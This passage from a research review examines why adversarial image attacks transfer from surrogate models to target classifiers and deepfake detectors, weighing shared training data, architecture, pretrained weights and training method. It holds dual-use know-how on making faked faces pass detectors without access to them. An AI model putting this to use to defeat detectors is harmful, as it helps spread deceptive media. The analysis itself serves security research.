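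Alecci and colleagues trained models to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each of these three tasks, they collected 10,000 pictures through Google and 10,000 through Bing. They trained 72 models in total, using three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) and four class balances, from an even split to 20/80. They then tested every possible pair of models within each task.

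Architecture mattered most. Attacks did best in the four combinations where surrogate and target had the same architecture, including the two where their training pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, the attacks had almost no success, even with training pictures from the same search engine. Simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it, beat the attacks computed on a surrogate in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly where architectures differed.

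The source of the data may matter more than these results suggest. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so two models with the same architecture probably also started from the same weights, which may explain much of the advantage that the paper attributes to architecture. The two sources were also similar, since Google and Bing search the same web. The researchers removed duplicates within each collection but do not mention removing pictures that appeared in both.

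Their separate analysis of source doesn't show how much a mismatch weakens an attack. It compares attacks from Bing surrogates on Google targets with attacks in the opposite direction, so the sources differ in every pair, and there are no matching pairs for comparison. The direction made some difference. The statistics are also confusing, because the paper describes a visible difference for men and women and almost none for cats and dogs, then reports a significant result for cats and dogs.

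The findings on class balance are clearer. When a class made up only 20% of the target's training data, attackers could easily make the target misread pictures of that class, but making it misread pictures of the common class was much harder. A classifier that looks for rare objects among many ordinary ones has this imbalance, so hiding a rare object from it might be easier than making an ordinary one look rare. Attacks also transferred better on some tasks than others. They transferred best when the task was telling men from women, where the models made the most mistakes, and poorly when it was telling bicycles from motorbikes, which the models did almost perfectly.

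Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to five detectors of faked faces. They kept the class balance fixed and used a budget of 9/255. These are the success rates of the strongest of their three attacks, counting every altered image that the target got wrong:

| Surrogate and target | Images from FaceForensics++ | Images from Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
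| Same detector | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Different detectors | 89.8% | 66.7% |

Serrano and colleagues trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++ and used Celeb-DF-V2 only for the images to alter, so the surrogate and target had the same training data in all four cases. The results in the right-hand column, which they call "cross-dataset", therefore don't support their conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. In the top row, the surrogate and target are the same model, so the fall from 99.6% to 65.1% can't be caused by a surrogate with different training data. It must have to do with the new images, which the detectors also handle worse without any attack.

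The left-hand column is more useful. According to the paper, the researchers trained the detectors from scratch, so different detectors had the same training data but no shared weights. The strongest attack reached 89.8%, and the other two reached 56.5% and 59.9%. Alecci and colleagues saw near-failure between architectures. The contrast suggests that a change of architecture is not a great obstacle when the training data are identical, at least for a strong attack on a task with two labels.

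Adversarial training again worked best on familiar data. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on examples from all three attacks and all five surrogates. The average success rate of attacks transferred between different detectors then fell from 68.7% to 6.2% on FaceForensics++ images, but rose from 55.8% to 57.0% on Celeb-DF-V2 images.

### No classes in common

In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) removed class overlap almost entirely. Their attacker has surrogates trained on public datasets and must alter images to fool a target with different labels and possibly a different image size. They compared existing attacks with two new ones designed for this setting, at a budget of 15/255. Each range in the table covers three or four targets and counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

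| Surrogates' training data | Targets | Simple one-step attack | One of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 classifiers | 48–73% | 78–84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifiers of bird species | 14–33% | 50–95% |
| CIFAR-10 and two parts of ImageNet | ImageNet classifiers, on 392 classes the surrogates had not seen | 7–9% | 24–43% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different labels but come from the same larger collection of tiny web photographs, so the first row is a case of shared source without shared classes. Even the simple attack misled the targets on about half to three quarters of the images, so transfer does not require a shared list of labels. The budget was large, though, and in a related test with surrogates from three datasets, reducing it to 8/255 cut the simple attack's success from 45–70% to 18–40%.

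The ImageNet row is harder to interpret. The surrogates were trained on two parts of the ImageNet collection used to train the targets, so the models presumably shared many training pictures. Yet the simple attack almost failed. One reason may be that the attacked images belonged to classes that the surrogates were not trained on. Another may be image size. The surrogates were trained on pictures at most 84 pixels wide, while the targets used pictures 224 or 299 pixels wide. In the CIFAR test, by contrast, all the pictures were 32 pixels wide. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

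The new attacks did better, but perhaps for reasons that have little to do with training data. Qin and colleagues took the alteration that one of these attacks had made for a single CIFAR-100 picture and added it to other pictures. It misled the target models 54% to 92% of the time, almost as often as alterations made for each picture. An alteration that works on so many pictures can't depend much on what each picture shows or on which examples the surrogate learned from. It more likely exploits a weakness that many image networks share, whatever their training data.

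## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

The most common explanation of transfer is that the training data cause it. The argument has three premises:

1. Datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.
2. Models trained separately on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features.
3. An alteration that reverses such a feature therefore misleads every model that relies on it.

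If all three premises are true, an attacker with similar data does not need the target's architecture or weights. The first has good experimental support. The second is harder to test because models that share data usually share other things too.

### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case for this explanation. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is zero. If the two possible labels *y* are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when

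E[ *y* × *f*(*x*) ] > 0

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the worst alteration δ that the perturbation budget allows:

E[ min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier must tell airfields (+1) from ports (−1) using two measurements. The first, the amount of long straight edges, averages 1 for airfields and −1 for ports, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, the strength of a faint texture, averages 0.01 for airfields and −0.01 for ports, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both follow a bell curve, a classifier using only the edges is right for about 84% of images, and one using only the texture is right for about 98%. The texture is more accurate because its two averages are further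 apart relative to its standard deviation.

If an attacker changes each measurement by 0.02, the classifier that uses edges is still right about 84% of the time. But the average texture of an airfield falls from 0.01 to −0.01, which is normal for a port, so the classifier that uses texture is now wrong about 98% of the time. Ordinary training favours texture because it rewards only accuracy on unaltered data. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which the data follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and proved that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the scale on which the data vary and the scale used to limit the attacker's changes.

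### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features by building training sets in which almost nothing else could be useful. They slightly altered a picture of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary trained classifier labelled it a cat, and then stored it with the label "cat". They did this to every picture, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

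On CIFAR-10, the new classifier did far better than the 10% it would get by guessing. If the alterations were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than that. The researchers also ran the test on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on real ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
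| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports the harder test, in which a fixed rule changes the labels, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". A classifier that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The trained classifier was 43.7% accurate, so it must have learned from something else in the pictures.

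Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations may make the images look slightly more like the new class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't easily explain the result with the fixed rule, where relying on the visible content would mostly lead a model to the wrong answer.

The result has also held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that several research groups examined the work in the online journal *Distill*, and that even the initial sceptics replicated and extended it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule.

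The real images in these tests came from the same dataset as the altered ones, though. A texture left by one type of camera, or by the way one archive compresses its files, could predict labels throughout that dataset and nowhere else. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses whether such features are real aspects of the world. Attackers can exploit them either way, as long as the target model learned them too. But if the features appear only in images from one source, an attacker who collects images elsewhere may miss them.

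### Whether other models learn the same features

The relabelling experiment already gives some evidence for the second premise, since the new classifier learned from alterations made using a different one. Ilyas and colleagues also made a fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture then did on real images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained model with that architecture. We would expect this if transfer comes from features that both models can learn.

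However, the experiment covered only five architectures and used the same dataset for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues infer that models trained on independent samples will also learn similar features, because the features belong to the distribution rather than to particular examples. The test by Bose and colleagues on separate parts of CIFAR-10 is consistent with this inference, but its networks all had the same architecture.

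Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection in the *Distill* discussion. He altered images so that they fooled one model but a group of identically trained models still gave the right label. In the relabelling experiment, a new classifier trained on these images learned nothing useful about real images. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where their classifiers scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about as good as guessing.

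So an alteration can fool a model without reversing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say their findings don't rule out other causes of adversarial examples. The objection weakens their account of transfer less, because the alterations that carried no feature also didn't transfer. But Nakkiran deliberately made them that way, so his test can't show how common they are in ordinary attacks.

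### Separating features from quirks of one model

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. They call an adversarial example that doesn't rely on features of the data an "adversarial bug". To identify one, they train four more copies of the attacked model, with the same architecture, images and training method but different random starting weights. Each copy turns an image into a list of probabilities, one per label, and the researchers average the four lists. They do this for the original image and for the altered one, then compute

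score = distance between the outputs for the original and altered images ÷ average distance between the outputs for real images of the two classes

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, which is zero if they are identical. If the distance between a dog and its altered version is 0.3, and the average distance between a real dog and a real cat is 0.6, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A score near 1 means the alteration changes the copies' output about as much as swapping the dog for a real cat would. A score near 0 means the copies' output barely changes, so the alteration exploits a quirk of the one model the attacker worked on.

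To check whether the score separates two things, the researchers applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial examples. Ordinary ones kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of those built not to transfer went back to the correct label.

The next table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1, for three ways of training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. An empty cell means the paper gives no figure for that budget.

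| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most successes at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255. Reversing a feature apparently takes a larger change than exploiting a quirk, which may be another reason transfer is weak at small budgets. The threshold depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, 10.3% of successes still scored below 0.1 at 8/255.

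Crawford and colleagues link the bugs to sharp places in the loss surface, which describes how the loss changes with the input. Around a bug, the loss for the wrong label is low only in a narrow region, so a small random change moves the image out of it. Around an adversarial example that uses a feature, the surface curves about as gently as it does around a real image.

Sharpness-aware training helps test this link. It searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, which tends to make the loss surface smoother. As the table shows, it removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to manipulate a feature stayed at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3/255. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, since they respond to different remedies.

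The score can't separate the effects of training data from those of architecture, because the four copies have the same architecture and training images as the attacked model. This limitation matters a great deal for an attacker who knows only the training data. If every ResNet-50 had the same weakness regardless of its training data, alterations that exploit it would score high and look like features of the data. The paper also acknowledges that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that the method assumes repeated training runs give similar models, which may not be true of every architecture and dataset.

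### The same images can yield different features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 paper by Ang Li and colleagues, disputes the account more directly. According to Crawford and colleagues, one of its arguments starts from another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image so that it kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. They then trained a new model on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, and it resisted attacks much better than an ordinary model does. They concluded that they had filtered the non-robust features out of the dataset.

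The filtering was far from complete, however. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, these were the accuracies under attack with full access to the model:

| Training | Accuracy at 3/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt images | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Li and colleagues took the gap between the last two rows as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues explain it differently. They scored successful attacks on the model trained on rebuilt images, and more than 90% of those at 8/255 scored above 0.1, so few were bugs. Ordinary training had apparently found non-robust features again in images that were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on both the dataset and how a model processes the input.

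If this is right, the first premise needs rewording. A dataset limits which features a model can learn, but the training method influences which of them it learns, so two models could train on identical images and still rely on different features.

### The angle between two gradients

The third premise is that a shared feature misleads both models, but it doesn't specify by how much. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) answer this geometrically, without mentioning features.

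The attacker moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. For a small step, the target's loss then rises by about

increase in loss ≈ ε × length of the target's gradient × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is the gradient alignment, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (In this formula, ε is the total length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and not the largest change to any one pixel.)

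Suppose an attacker takes a step of length 0.5 along the surrogate's gradient, the target's gradient has length 4, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.2. The target's loss then rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4. An attacker with full access could follow the target's gradient instead, so the cosine would be 1 and the loss would rise by 2.0, five times as much.

A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, which is much closer alignment than chance would produce between two directions in image space. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions almost any two random directions are very close to a right angle. Their cosine is typically about 1/√12,288, or 0.009. A random step of the same length would therefore change the loss by only about 0.018, in either direction. The surrogate's step has about 22 times that effect, so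 two models can share many adversarial examples even when their gradients are 78 degrees apart.

Under the formula, a larger budget can also make up for a low cosine. If the cosine is 0.2, a step five times as long would make up the whole disadvantage, as long as the target's gradient stays the same along the step. In deep networks the gradient usually changes, so this is only a rough guide.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a different 5,900 from the same collection, and never queried the target. The models included linear classifiers and small neural networks, so the surrogate and target were often of quite different kinds. In pairs with higher alignment, attacks built on the surrogate tended to do a larger share of the damage possible with full access to the target. Experiments on detecting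 malicious Android apps confirmed the main findings.

Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of the data, or 1,180 digits, did about as well on average. This is some of the best evidence that training on data from the same source leads models to make the same mistakes, because the models were trained on different images and, in many pairs, had different architectures. However, the task had two labels and small, plain images, and the models were tiny by current standards.

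Gradient alignment measures how well an attack transfers between models more than it explains why, since shared features, a shared architecture or shared starting weights would each produce it. An attacker without access to the target model can't compute it, because the formula needs the target's gradient.

One quantity in the formula, the length of the target's gradient, does not depend on the surrogate. The longer this gradient is, the more harm an attack can do at a given alignment. In the experiments, models that the researchers kept simpler during training had shorter gradients and resisted attacks better than others of the same type.

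### Why smooth surrogates transfer better

Simple models also tended to make better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues explain this by how much a surrogate's loss at a given image changes when they retrain the surrogate on another sample from the same source. If the loss changes a lot, an alteration that raises it probably exploits peculiarities of one training set. A simple model's loss changes less, so an alteration that raises it is more likely to work on a model trained on other examples.

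Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that this is only part of the explanation. They set out to explain why adversarial training with a very small budget makes a model a better surrogate, while a large budget makes it a worse one.

Adversarially training a surrogate with a small budget can help attacks transfer, while a larger budget can hurt. One proposed explanation is that the training has two opposing effects. It makes the surrogate smoother, meaning its gradient changes more slowly as the input changes. A direction that raises the loss at one point then usually still raises it nearby, so the alteration depends less on the surrogate's exact shape. But the training also turns the surrogate's gradient away from the target's. At small budgets, smoothness improves quickly while the gradients' alignment falls slowly. At larger budgets, the surrogate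 is already about as smooth as it can get, and alignment keeps falling.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a shift in the data causes the loss of alignment. The surrogate learns partly from adversarial images, which may lie outside the region that natural images occupy, while the target learned from natural images only. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common techniques that change the training data in other ways:

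- Cutout blanks out part of an image.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- Cutmix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels.
- Label smoothing leaves the images alone and makes each label slightly less certain.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over four target architectures. By the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if both models label the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly.

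| How the surrogate was trained | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 80% | 65% |
| Mixup | 60% | 34% |
| Cutmix | 48% | 19% |
| Label smoothing | 50% | 53% |

A surrogate with ordinary training reached 81%. None of the four techniques improved on that, and strong cutmix removed about three quarters of the effect. All of these surrogates started from CIFAR-10's images, so an attacker with the right images can still end up with a poor surrogate by processing them differently from the target's developers.

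All four techniques reduced alignment, but most of them also made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so either change could explain the lower success rates. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother, yet success still fell from 81% to about half, so lost alignment is the likelier cause there. However, label smoothing doesn't change the images, so it is at least as much a change of training method as a data distribution shift.

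The best results came from methods that improve smoothness without changing the data. Surrogates with sharpness-aware training reached 97%. Most of the gain at a budget of 8/255 must come from something other than the removal of bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training does remove bugs, which leaves fewer quirks in the surrogate to use up an attack's budget. But they found almost no bugs at 8/255 even in ordinary models, at least when they tested for transfer between copies of one architecture. The main source of the gain is perhaps quirks that belong to an architecture and not to a single model.

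Zhang and colleagues also adapt a proof that sets a minimum for the probability of transfer. This minimum rises with gradient alignment and the surrogate's smoothness, and falls as either model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Because it uses the lowest alignment found on any input, it is more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting a success rate.

### A shared training method as a rival cause

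If the training method influences which features a model learns, two models might make the same mistakes because their developers used the same one. Adversarial training is the clearest example.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, collected 36 architectures, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They report accuracy after the attack.

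| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

In the first column, the targets, their training data and the surrogates' architectures are the same in both rows, and only the surrogates' training method differs. The targets' accuracy is 48% with ordinary surrogates and 13% with adversarially trained ones. Before the attack, most of the adversarially trained models for which the paper gives figures labelled between 56% and 69% of images correctly. A target that starts at 65% would therefore lose about a quarter of its accuracy with ordinary surrogates and about four fifths with adversarially trained ones.

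Adversarially trained surrogates kept their advantage when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was a vision transformer, a newer and quite different design, and vice versa. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on features people can recognise. When they mapped which pixels mattered most for a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network emphasised the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one emphasised feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures are weak evidence.

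The result also fits the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found. Awad and colleagues capped input changes at only 2/255 during adversarial training, so their surrogates had the "little robustness" that makes a model smoother while only slightly reducing its alignment. Surrogates trained to withstand larger changes might have done worse.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that tests with a perturbation budget of 16/255 can exaggerate how much models' vulnerabilities overlap, because changes that large may simply damage a picture's visible content. In their own test at that budget, a basic attack fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time when it was crafted on one adversarially trained surrogate, and 6.2% when it was crafted on an ordinary one.

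They therefore used 4/255 for their main tests, and counted only pictures that every model classified correctly before the attack. They also mapped which pixels each model was most sensitive to. The maps from ordinary classifiers were noisy and had little in common, but in adversarially trained ones the sensitive pixels clustered on the main object, and the maps agreed better across architectures.

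The agreement in the maps led to only modest transfer. The basic attack transferred between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures 5.8% of the time on average. Even with full access to the target, the same attack succeeded on only 14% to 42% of pictures. Depending on the target, attacks transferred from the other architectures succeeded 12% to 23% as often as attacks with full access. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that model every time, but fooled other ordinary models only 2.8% of the time. So adversarially trained models have fewer weaknesses than ordinary models, but seem to share a larger proportion of them.

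Wang and colleagues also paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and tried seven attacks in each direction. Attacks made on the ordinary model fooled the other at most 2.2% of the time, and those in the opposite direction at most 6.4%. Sharing an architecture and a task is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer at a small perturbation budget when the training methods differ. An outsider who correctly guessed which public data an intelligence service had trained its model on would still have to guess whether the developers had used adversarial training.

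## Separating training data from backbones and pretrained weights

Developers usually fine-tune a public pretrained model, so two models can resemble each other before either learns its task. An attack may transfer between them because of this resemblance rather than because of the data their developers added.

The models may share a design, pretraining data or starting weights:

| What the pair shares | One model | The other model |
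|---|---|---|
| Design only | ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-34 pretrained on photographs of faces |
| Pretraining data only | ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Starting weights | ResNet-34 from a public ImageNet file, fine-tuned on swapped faces | ResNet-34 from the same file, fine-tuned on edited faces |

Models that start from the same pretrained weights share a design, because a file of weights fits only one design, and they also share pretraining data. The reverse isn't true. If two teams each pretrain a ResNet-34 on ImageNet from different random weights, their models share the design and the pretraining data but not the pretrained weights.

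### Sixty deepfake detectors

The largest experiment that varies these factors separately is the one by Mamede and colleagues. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which label a picture of a face as real or fake. The detectors cover every combination of these choices:

- **Backbone:** three convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three vision transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).
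- **Pretraining:** classifying ImageNet pictures, or recognising people in a public collection of face photographs.
- **Training data:** fakes made by swapping faces, by giving a face someone else's movements, by generating a whole face or by editing one, or all four types together.

Each of the 60 detectors served as a surrogate for the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs. The researchers altered the same 2,000 fake images against each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, so that the images would pass as real.

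The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard package that runs several attacks in turn against the surrogate, and CW-EOT, which looks for an alteration that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or noisy. Their average success rates against the detector they were run on were 99.78% and 99.96%, respectively. Against other detectors, AutoAttack averaged only 7.21% and CW-EOT 19.52%.

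To isolate each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared surrogate-target pairs that differed only in that factor. For pretraining, they fixed each detector's backbone and training data. The surrogate might be a ResNet-34 trained on swapped faces, and the target a ViT-B/16 trained on edited faces. Each can have either kind of pretraining, so there are four such pairs, two with matching pretraining and two without. The gain from sharing pretraining is the average success rate of the matching pairs minus that of the non-matching pairs. The researchers repeated this for every combination of backbones and training data and averaged the gains.

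The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Two detectors share an architecture family if both are convolutional networks or both are transformers. The row for shared architecture family leaves out pairs with the same backbone.

| Shared factor | Comparisons | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 90 | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
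| Pretraining | 870 | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 132 | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family | 100 | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Sharing any of these factors helped both attacks. Under AutoAttack, a shared backbone helped seven times as much as shared training data, but under CW-EOT, shared training data helped more. The main pattern held when the researchers left out all the detectors with a given backbone or training set.

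So the effect of shared training data depends heavily on the attack. AutoAttack's gain of 3.19 points is small in absolute terms, but its success rates were so low that the gain is more than two fifths of its 7.21% average.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between models, though they didn't measure gradients or features to check. Crawford and colleagues found that small random changes to an image usually undo alterations built not to transfer, which suggests a more specific explanation. CW-EOT searches for alterations that survive such changes, so it may favour features of the data. AutoAttack doesn't, so it may more often exploit quirks of the surrogate, which would help only if the target shares them.

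### Gains that shared weights can't explain

We can use the number of comparisons in each row to check how much of the gain could come from shared starting weights. Mamede and colleagues don't do the calculations below, but the results follow from their published figures and experimental design.

Training data is the simplest case. Each comparison fixes the surrogate's backbone and pretraining, and the target's. With 12 combinations of backbone and pretraining, there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible comparisons. Twelve of these drop out because the surrogate and target have the same backbone and pretraining, so giving them the same training data would make them the same detector. In the remaining 132, the two detectors differ in backbone, pretraining or both, so they never start from the same pretrained file. Shared starting weights therefore can't explain any of the 19.03 points under CW-EOT.

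The gain does not depend on a shared backbone either. Only 12 of the 132 comparisons involve two detectors with the same backbone. Even if sharing training data had added 100 points in each of those, the other 120 would still need to average a gain of 10.9 points to produce the overall figure.

To account for pretraining, the detector pairs also have to be split by whether their backbones match. There are 6 × 6 pairs of backbones and 5 × 5 pairs of training sets, or 900 combinations. Removing the 30 that pair a detector with itself leaves 870. In 750 of these, the backbones differ, so the detectors can't share starting weights. In the other 120, the backbones are the same, so detectors with matching pretraining also share their starting weights.

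Suppose that shared weights were as powerful as they could possibly be, and each of those 120 comparisons gained 100 points. The total gain over all 870 comparisons under CW-EOT is 870 × 21.25, or 18,487.5 points. The average for the other 750 is then

(18,487.5 − 120 × 100) / 750 = 8.65 points

This is a minimum, and the true figure is probably much higher, because a gain of 100 points would require the attack to go from never working to always working. If the 120 comparisons gained 40 points each, for instance, the other 750 would average 18.25. At the bottom of the confidence interval, 16.42, the minimum is still about 3 points.

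So under CW-EOT, sharing pretraining helps even when the detectors can't share any starting weights. The same calculation is inconclusive for AutoAttack, because the total gain is 870 × 9.39, or about 8,169 points, and the 120 comparisons could supply all of it by gaining about 68 points each.

It is less clear what the detectors with matching pretraining have in common. The two kinds of pretraining differ in both images and task, since one model learns to name objects and the other to tell people apart. They also mostly differ in pixel rescaling and fine-tuning settings. Any of these differences could contribute to the 21.25 points, so the figure can't be attributed to pretraining data alone.

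### What sharing a backbone adds

The 22.34 points for a shared backbone under AutoAttack don't by themselves show that backbone design matters most. In 40 of the 90 comparisons, the surrogate and target also have the same pretraining, so the detectors with matching backbones start from the same weights. The other 50 comparisons test the effect of design without shared weights.

When pretraining differed, AutoAttack succeeded 2% of the time in one direction and 3% in the other. Allowing for rounding, the average over these 1,800 pairs was at most about 3%. One sixth of the pairs shared a backbone. Even if every success came from that sixth, its success rate would be about 18%, so sharing a backbone without the pretrained weights could have added at most about 18 points.

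The total gain over the 90 comparisons is 90 × 22.34, or about 2,011 points. The 50 comparisons without shared weights account for at most 50 × 18 = 900 of these, so the other 40 account for at least 1,111, or an average of about 28 points each. If design alone had no effect, those 40 would have gained an average of about 50 points each.

| Detectors have the same design and | Gain under AutoAttack |
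|---|---|
| different pretraining | 18 points or less |
| the same starting weights | about 28 points or more |

Under AutoAttack, much of the apparent effect of the backbone therefore occurs only when the detectors also start from the same pretrained weights. This doesn't prove that the weights are responsible, because detectors that start from the same weights also share their pretraining data. The experiment has no pair with the same design and pretraining data but separately trained weights, which would show whether the effect requires shared weights or only shared pretraining images. For CW-EOT, the published averages are too high for this calculation to separate the two groups.

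### What counts as different training data

All the detectors were trained on the same real photographs, so two detectors with "different" training data differ only in their fakes, and even those come from the same public collection. The 19.03 points are therefore the gain from also sharing the fakes. Attacks might transfer less well between two detectors with no training images in common than between the non-matching pairs in this experiment.

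When Mamede and colleagues gave two detectors the same training data, they used exactly the same images, not separate samples of the same kind of image, such as swapped faces. Unlike the overlap experiments by Richards and colleagues, theirs can't show whether an attacker needs the identical images or only others from the same source. An outsider who collects their own images would need to know this before using the 19.03 points as an estimate.

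Part of the gain may also come from which fakes the surrogate can recognise. A detector trained only on edited faces may already take a swapped face for a real one. CW-EOT stops altering an image once the surrogate confidently labels it as real, so it might change the swapped face very little, and a target that recognises swapped faces would still detect it. This puts an attacker whose surrogate learned from the wrong fakes at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the two detectors rely on different non-robust features.

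The detectors' accuracy suggests that this could happen often. Mamede and colleagues measured the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image, which is 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on one type of fake averaged 93.1% on that type. The attacked images were a mixture of all four types, and on such a mixture the average across all 60 detectors was only 75.3%.

The detectors trained on all four types give some evidence about partial overlap. Under CW-EOT, attacks between them and detectors trained only on swapped faces, face movements or generated faces succeeded 24% to 34% of the time. The rate was 13% to 14% between them and detectors trained only on edited faces, even though the combined set includes every edited face those detectors learned from. An attacker who holds part of the target's data, or all of it mixed with other images, can't infer much about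 an attack's chance of success from the size of the overlap.

Mamede and colleagues trained each detector once, using the same random seed for all of them. They calculated the confidence intervals by leaving out one detector at a time, which shows how much the results depend on particular detectors but not how much the results would change if the detectors were retrained. Separate teams would also use different seeds, so their models might be less alike than these detectors.

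### Choosing the best surrogate afterwards

An average over all surrogates includes many that are poorly matched to the target. Mamede and colleagues therefore also calculated a success rate that counted an image as a success if the target misread at least one of the versions made on the eligible surrogates.

| Eligible surrogates | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 59 | 7.21% | 19.52% | |
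| Best of all 59 | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best, with close matches excluded | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The last row excludes surrogates that share the target's backbone or whose training set contains all of the target's fakes. Removing them cuts AutoAttack's result by about two thirds and CW-EOT's by less than a third. This fits the earlier finding that AutoAttack depends more on the backbone.

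The 64.48% is an upper bound on what these surrogates and attacks could achieve, because picking the version that worked for each image requires seeing the target's outputs. For a target trained on one type of fake, 30 surrogates remain after the exclusions, and two attacks give 60 versions of each image. An attacker who can't query the target has to choose one of the 60 in advance.

With so many versions, even a weak attack can produce a high success rate. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 60 would succeed for 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%, of images. Real versions aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't describe the experiment, but it shows that a best-of-60 result is a poor measure of how well a single attempt works.

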